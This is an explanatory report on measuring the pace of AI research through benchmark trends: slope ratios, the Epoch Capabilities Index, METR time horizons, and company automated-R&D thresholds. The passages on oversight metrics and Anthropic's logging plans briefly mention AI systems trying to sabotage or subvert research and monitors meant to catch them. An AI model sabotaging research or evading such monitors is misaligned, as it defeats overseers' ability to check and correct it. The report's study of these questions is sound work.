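# Benchmark Improvement as a Measure of the Pace of AI Research and Development

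## What is measured, and what would count as faster research

AI developers and the analysts who follow them judge AI progress largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A typical one holds a few hundred programming problems, each with automatic tests for the solution, and a model's score is the share of problems it solves. Scores on many benchmarks have risen fast, and some researchers treat the speed of the rise as a measure of how fast AI research is moving. Some also look in the scores for signs that AI systems, which now write much of the code inside AI companies, are speeding up that research.

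Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The frontier is the best result that any model has achieved up to a given date. Because the frontier can never fall, how steeply it rises is more informative than the fact that it rises.

### The work behind a score

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the automation of AI research, held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with researchers from AI companies, policy experts and forecasters. The report counts any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems as AI research and development (R&D), and divides this work roughly by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, choose among ideas,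 design experiments and decide which projects get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets.

A researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it saw easy problems before hard ones. She designs an experiment with two small models that differ only in the order of their training problems. She then starts the training runs, long computations in which each model's internal numbers adjust to the data, and someone watches them for signs of failure. Finally she analyses the results, and if the gain looks real, her company may use the method in its next large model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same four stages (ideas, design, running, analysis) and examines how much progress AI has made in each. Coding agents have made large gains on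 the design stage, which is mostly programming. AI systems also help to plot results and find patterns in the analysis stage. In an early experiment on the ideas stage, AI systems predicted which of two research proposals would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI can look after large training runs.

The inputs to AI research and development are labour, compute and data, and the outputs are new methods and, eventually, trained models. Benchmarks measure how well the finished models perform, not how many people, chips or failed experiments it took to produce them. A company can double its inputs without doubling its output, because researchers may be waiting for computing time or running out of good ideas.

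AI blurs the distinction between research inputs and outputs because a model produced by research can then do some of the labour. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand simulated task settings for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the gains could compound. People want to learn from the benchmark trend whether this is happening.

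### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose the best model scores 100 points on an open-ended capability scale at the end of 2023, 110 at the end of 2024, 120 at the end of 2025 and 140 at the end of 2026. The level at the end of 2026 is 140. The rate was 10 points a year for the first two years and 20 in the third. The acceleration is the change in the rate. One way to express it is the slope ratio, which is the recent rate divided by the earlier one. In this example, the slope ratio is 20 divided by 10, or 2.

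If 2026 had ended at 130 instead, the year would still have brought a record score, and probably headlines, but no acceleration. Most news about benchmarks reports score levels, but a claim that research has sped up requires the slope ratio, which takes several years of comparable scores to calculate.

A slope ratio compares the present with the past, not with what would have happened without AI. It can therefore differ from the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall rate of AI progress. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so that unaided researchers would have managed only 5 points in 2026, but AI tools kept the rate at 10. The progress multiplier is then 2, although the slope ratio is 1 and the graph is a straight line. Conversely, if a company buys many more chips, the line can bend sharply upward even if AI assistance has contributed nothing.

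### Two meanings of "AI-driven improvement"

People use the phrase for two rather different things.

On one reading, faster research means that models get better while AI helps to build them. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model R&D, up from none in February, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with the model. These percentages describe the research process but don't measure how much sooner the next model arrived as a result.

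On the other reading, someone gives an AI agent a scored problem and lets it try to raise the score by itself. Such tests exist for machine-learning competitions and for the replication of published papers, among other tasks. They can show that an agent can do a piece of research work. Evidence for one reading is only indirect evidence for the other, because a company whose agents do well on these tests may still have to wait for chips or for managers' decisions, and a company can gain a lot from AI assistants that would fail if left alone.

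### From scores to AI's contribution

The argument from benchmark scores to AI speeding up its own development has four steps:

1. Scores have risen, so models have become more capable.
2. Capability has been growing faster than it used to.
3. The faster growth comes from better methods and not just from more computing power.
4. AI systems account for a substantial part of the better methods.

Inferring capability from benchmark scores assumes that the tasks represent work that matters outside the test. Chan and colleagues list several reasons to doubt this. Real research has vague goals, long horizons and messy feedback, which benchmarks mostly lack. Test questions taken from public sources can leak into training data. The software around a model can change its score substantially. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between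 them.

Measuring how fast capability improves requires a scale on which a ten-point gain means the same at the bottom as at the top. A plain percentage doesn't meet this requirement, because scores cannot exceed 100%. It also requires the right dates, and companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a trend plotted by release date can put a jump in the wrong month.

To attribute a benchmark gain to better methods, one has to know how much compute went into each model and separate its effect from that of better algorithms and data. Outsiders often can't do either very well. To attribute the better methods to AI, one has to estimate what the same researchers would have achieved without it, during a period when they also gained staff, compute for experiments, and ideas from competitors.

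If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier steps hold, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. That estimate is too low if independent evidence, such as interviews or records of how researchers spend their time, supports the last step, because the conclusion then doesn't depend on the scores alone.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this kind of argument about Anthropic in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It had also spent eleven weeks investigating the company's internal research, so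 it had evidence beyond the benchmark scores.

### Thresholds that depend on the pace

The rate matters because people need time to react. Toner and colleagues warn that automating AI research may leave humans with less understanding and control of the process, and with less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

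Some AI companies have written the pace of progress into their safety rules. The most explicit example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Either of two conditions meets its threshold for automated R&D. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". According to a footnote, this means as much progress in one year "as one would see in two years at ...".

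The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to headcount, compute or general productivity. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued. These conditions cover most of the four-step argument, but set a weaker standard of proof ("plausible") for AI's own contribution.

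Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithmic efficiency also triples, making the same compute go three times as far. Together they give a ninefold gain in effective compute. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year. If compute still grows only threefold in that year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would normally take three years. On these assumptions, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace.

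Anthropic revised the wording during 2026. Version 3.0, in February, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 clarified in April that it did not (Anthropic, 2026). Under the July revision, Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it believes progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Its reason is that such a trend may simply continue, and the threshold is meant to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement. This is defensible, but it means that AI can speed up progress greatly without the threshold being counted as crossed, as long as something else holds down the overall pace.

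The words "or expect" also matter because, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind the models in that trend is already over. Anthropic relied on expectation when it told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold. However, METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

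If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models. It also plans ambitious security research and risk reports with outside review. The threshold is meant to match the policy's category of "highly capable" models. Anthropic has committed to delay development if it has such a model and a clear lead over every competitor, until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The policy's text may change again, since in early November the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

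OpenAI and Google DeepMind set comparable thresholds in 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as assigning a strong mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher. One way to reach the "Critical" level was to produce improvements the size of a model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rates, without specifying a number, and another for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams at similar cost. The OpenAI criteria may be out of date, since the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*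 (Constantin, 2026). Under the 2025 text, a company whose progress had only doubled would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for pace.

### Other things one could measure

Benchmark improvement is one of many possible measures of the pace of AI research. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Five come from experiments: AI performance on research tasks, comparisons of AI with humans and mixed teams on those tasks, tests of whether oversight would catch an AI trying to sabotage research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Two come from surveys on how much staff think AI speeds them up and on AI's part in high-stakes decisions. Three come from records of a company's daily operations: how researchers spend their time,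 how often AI-generated work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The last four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of compute among activities, compute's share of R&D spending, and the list of actions that AI systems may take with or without human approval. Only five of the fourteen bear on the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues propose reading the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

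OpenAI has since proposed another measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other evaluations, to set agreed limits on how capable AI systems may become. These limits would apply to the level of capability, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress. Perplexity does not require choosing test questions, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published past perplexity figures for its own models, using internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

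## How many benchmark scores become one scale

Calculating a slope ratio requires several years of comparable scores, and few benchmarks last that long. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks and collects results from others, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To measure progress over longer periods, analysts either combine many benchmarks into one scale or look for a unit that doesn't depend on any particular test.

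### Why a single benchmark is not enough

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, went from almost unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. It launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch issued *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

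The tier is a poor measure of pace when scores are very low or very high. A model that scores 5% could improve a great deal at mathematics without solving one more problem. Once a model has scored 97.6%, the next can gain at most 2.4 points, however good it is.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch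 rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests. A model that wrote a correct solution every time could therefore score only about 84%. A model that had memorized the original solutions from its training data might score higher, because its code would pass the faulty tests too. So faulty tests make progress look slower near the top, while leaked problems make it look faster if newer models have seen more of them. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell how much the two errors cancel out.

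SWE-bench Verified is not an isolated case. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch graded one more benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge another four.

### Item response theory

Exam designers faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because they wanted to compare pupils who sat different papers, some harder than others. PIRLS, an international reading assessment, gives each pupil only some of its questions but still places all pupils on one scale. It does this with item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together. *AI Measurement Science* argues for using such methods in AI, on the grounds that average accuracy on a dataset is a poor guide to how a model's abilities carry over to anything else.

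The theory gives the chance P that a test-taker answers a question correctly as the logistic function of a(θ − b):

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured in the same units. The slope a describes how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The constant e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. With a slope of 1, a test-taker succeeds 27% of the time when ability is one unit below difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, 88% when it is two units above, and 95% when it is three units above.

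The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so percentage points are a poor measure of progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from about 75% to 85% over roughly the same period. In percentage points, the first gain is twice as big as the second. Solving the formula for a(θ − b) makes it almost three times as big, 1.85 units against 0.64. But if the slope of GPQA Diamond were only about a third of the slope of Humanity's Last Exam, both gains would reflect the same growth in ability. A method for combining benchmarks therefore has to estimate their slopes as well as their difficulties.

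Suppose two models, X and Y, have each taken two of three benchmarks, and all three have a slope of 1.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | not taken |
| Model Y | not taken | 88% | 27% |

1. The scale needs a starting point, so set the difficulty of Easy to 0. X scored 88% there, which puts it two units higher. The ability of X is 2.
2. X scored 50% on Medium, so Medium is exactly as difficult as X is able. Its difficulty is also 2.
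3. Y scored 88% on Medium, two units above that difficulty. The ability of Y is 4.
4. Y scored 27% on Hard, one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. The difficulty of Hard is 5.

The scale now gives predictions for the empty cells. X is three units below Hard and should score about 5% on it. Although Y was never tested on Easy, where the scale starts, it still has a position four units above Easy and should score about 98% on it.

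This comparison depends entirely on Medium, the only benchmark that both models took. If Y was tested under unusually favourable conditions and should have scored 73% on Medium, Y's estimated ability drops from 4 to 3 and Hard's estimated difficulty drops from 5 to 4. Y also drops to 3 if Medium's slope is really 2, because a score of 88% then means Y is one unit above Medium's difficulty instead of two. The four scores are just enough to determine the two abilities and the two remaining difficulties. Estimating the slopes, or checking whether the curve fits at all, requires more models and more benchmarks in common.

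Scores near 100% are also much less informative than they look. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units of estimated ability, but going from 98% to 99% adds 0.7. On a nearly saturated benchmark, a few errors in the answer key can therefore change a model's estimated ability more than a real improvement does.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this curve to build the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Standard item response theory uses right or wrong answers to individual questions. Question-level results are unavailable for many AI benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as one item and used its average score in place of the chance of a correct answer. They acknowledge that, with this method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

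The dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. There are 255 unknowns to estimate: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A standard least-squares program starts with all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The program is not given the models' release dates or how much compute went into them, so the method does not assume the rising trend in the results.

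The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predictions stay the same. The predictions also stay the same if every ability and difficulty doubles while the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

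The public ECI uses the same kind of scale, stretched to larger numbers, and now includes 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. For example, GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of about 139, solved 8% of FrontierMath's private problems, while GPT-5 mini, at about 142, solved 19%. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, so readers can convert an ECI value into expected scores.

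The fitted curves describe each model's overall ability with one number. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they explained 81% of the variation on average, which is good for such a simple statistical model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. If so, a company's models can rise on the index partly because the mix of benchmarks suits them.

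Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first and most of their data therefore come from the flat lower end of the curve. These benchmarks matter most for separating the latest models. Epoch AI says that the limiting factor in its study of whether the trend has steepened was the shortage of benchmarks that span enough model releases. A good fit also doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the scale represent equal progress.

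### Anthropic's version

In April 2026 Anthropic began tracking its own progress with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a copy of Epoch's method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company built it. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The same model with and without step-by-step reasoning counts as two models. For the trend, Anthropic uses only the best configuration of each model and skips models that didn't advance its own frontier.

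Anthropic fits internal and public scores together, but few evaluations and models appear in both sets to link them, as Medium did in the example above. With a weak link, Anthropic's models as a group could be scored too high or too low relative to other companies' models, and Anthropic warns that AECI and public ECI values are not directly comparable. The weak link affects the trend among Claude models less, provided the same internal benchmarks cover older and newer models, because an error that shifts or stretches the whole group's scores does not change the ratio of two slopes.

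Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in the method. A different but equally reasonable selection can make a new model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic estimates error bars by refitting the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most benchmarks were too easy for it and few were near its level. Refitting on random subsets also can't correct for a bias that all the benchmarks share. METR pointed to one such bias in its November review, noting that the index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

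### Time horizons

An ECI value means nothing to someone who hasn't used the models or seen the benchmarks. METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR has people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. AI models then try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

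P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and ln is the natural logarithm. When t = h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% horizon. This is the formula of item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The important change is that the difficulty comes from timing people rather than from the scores of other models.

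METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes. One model's horizon can therefore vary by a factor of more than ten depending on the required success rate, and neither figure measures how long the model itself works.

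Using the logarithm of human time assumes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line. A model that crosses the flat stretch multiplies its time horizon by ten or more with little extra ability, so the doubling time for that period is too short and overstates the pace of progress.

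The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, estimates how this uncertainty affects the results. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is as expected, since an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and recent models look worse than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

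A new set of tasks can also change the slope of the trend. METR (2026) reported that changing its tasks and testing software in January 2026 lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The measured trend became steeper, although the new doubling time still lay within the old confidence interval.

The method fails when a model solves nearly every task in the set, because the 50% point then lies beyond most of the data and its estimate depends on a few long tasks. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses this problem. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Horizons of 16 and 60 hours differ by almost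 two doublings, or about eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Above 16 hours, METR's chart could no longer show whether the pace had changed.

### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, 2026, covers public models and adds a new index, the MCI, to the time horizon. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

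METR tested judgment with work that matters for AI research. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Current agents also showed limits on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, completing 46% of them in October by the company's internal estimate.

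The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the new tasks show why. Few organisations can pay several skilled people to spend weeks on the same task just to time them, so METR relies on estimates for the longest tasks. This makes the time horizon's natural unit, which was its main attraction, partly a matter of opinion. Open-ended work also needs human judges, who are slower than automatic tests and may disagree.

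The evaluation-design task has the same weakness as FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch. If no model produces anything useful, the result shows that the ability is missing but not how fast models are approaching it. Researchers can measure a rate of improvement only on tasks that models already complete some of the time, and at present those are mostly tasks with answers a computer can check. These tasks are also the easiest to train models on, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, needs a clear signal of success. The measured pace may therefore be faster than the pace across research work as a whole.

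### The same model under different test conditions

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and manages what it remembers between steps, but all these scales treat the score as the model's alone. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

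The best model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% over six months is 5.8 units, and the change from switching the harness on a single day is 6.4 units. The harness figure is sensitive to the exact higher score, and would fall to 4.1 if that score were 99% instead of 99.9%. Even so, the harness made a difference comparable to half a year of new models.

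The ECI cannot fully separate the two effects. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources, which generally don't use the same harness for every model. If developers build better harnesses and report scores obtained with them, part of the rise in the index comes from the harnesses.

Using one harness for every model avoids that problem but can miss real progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR did not use in its tests. That improvement should count when measuring what AI can do for a programmer, but not when measuring how fast models improve. It also counts toward the pace of AI research as a whole, since building a better harness is research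 too, but the analyst then has to test older models with the best harness they can use, so that old and new models are compared at their best.

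## When a steeper trend is real

The slope ratio compares a later rate of improvement with an earlier one, so it depends on where an analyst splits the series of scores. When the series includes only a few models, moving the split by one model can change the ratio a lot.

The table shows seven invented models, each of which set a record on an open-ended scale.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
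|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years after A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Score | 100 | 104 | 109 | 112 | 120 | 127 | 136 |

A simple way to get the two rates is to draw a straight line from the first model to the breakpoint and another from there to the last model. With the breakpoint at D, scores rise by 8 points a year before it and 16 after it, so the slope ratio is 2. With the breakpoint one model later, at E, the rates are 10 and 16, and the ratio is 1.6. With the breakpoint one model earlier, at C, the rates are 9 and 13.5, and the ratio is 1.5, so an analyst would find that the rate of progress had doubled only by choosing D.

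A computer can instead choose the breakpoint by trying every date and keeping the one that fits best. But this procedure will find a bend in almost any series, because random errors make even a steady trend look slightly crooked. The analyst therefore also has to check whether the bent line fits much better than a straight one, and how much the result changes when the data change slightly.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies both checks to the ECI, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate breakpoints, April 8, 2024 fit best. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times. A line with a bend fit better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra bend. The 90% interval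 ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the speed-up could be anywhere from modest to threefold.

### Eight curves and four measures

Progress could take shapes other than a line with one bend. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

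The slowest candidate was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Four others steepened smoothly at different speeds, and another was a line with an optional break. The last was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem in steps before answering, a method OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024.

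A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch AI judged the candidates by their predictions. For the ECI, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to June 2024.
2. Predict the scores of later models and record the typical error over the next six months.
3. Add the next data point, refit each curve and predict again, until the data run out.

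In this method, called expanding-window validation, the best curve is the one with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also left out single models or short periods to see whether that changed which curve was best.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several of the smoothly steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

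Epoch AI offers two explanations for why WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a real acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

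The study also has limits that more data would not remove. Epoch AI restricted the five smooth curves, including the hyperbola, so that they could not bend downward. The curves could therefore represent steady or accelerating progress, but could not represent a gradual slowdown well. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models relies on hindsight, since nobody could have known in early 2024 that it would matter. It also doesn't isolate one cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more compute to answer each question in the same few months.

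### The public trend to November 2026

Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI with data up to September 1, 2026, and found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate, and it has been straight since then. On this evidence, the pace increased once, around 2024, and then held steady for two years.

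The older rate depends heavily on one model. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023, and the next record-setter, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points more. Without GPT-4, a least-squares line through the other nine non-reasoning record-setters rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4.

| Models used for the earlier rate | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Slope ratio |
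|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| Non-reasoning record-setters from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| The same without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3 |

GPT-4 belongs in the data, because a year without a clearly better model is evidence of slow progress. But removing this one model out of 23 lowers the slope ratio from 2.2 to 1.3, so the ratio is imprecise. The timing also complicates the usual explanation that reasoning models sped up progress. Non-reasoning models were already improving fast from early 2024, and even the latest date in the 90% interval for the breakpoint, August 19, 2024, comes before the first reasoning model. Something else could have sped up progress first. The early breakpoint could also be a side effect of the method, since two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump and may bend too early as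 a result.

Two releases since September have tested the newer trend. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a date for which the line predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 169, which is high but within the range. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174. The line predicts 167.9 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend.

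Fable 5.2's score is almost exactly at the upper end of the 90% range, which is 173.9. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, so it matters little whether the score is slightly inside or outside the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart consider the jump notable and mention the discussion about AI's contributions to AI research, but stress that the score is one data point.

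A new rate calculated from the latest records depends on which record it starts from. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the frontier rose at 27 points a year, 1.9 times the trend. Starting one record earlier, with GPT-5.5 Pro in April, gives 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the trend. Both figures also depend heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Several more models well above the old trend line would make a much stronger case for a second acceleration.

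### Capability has no natural vertical axis

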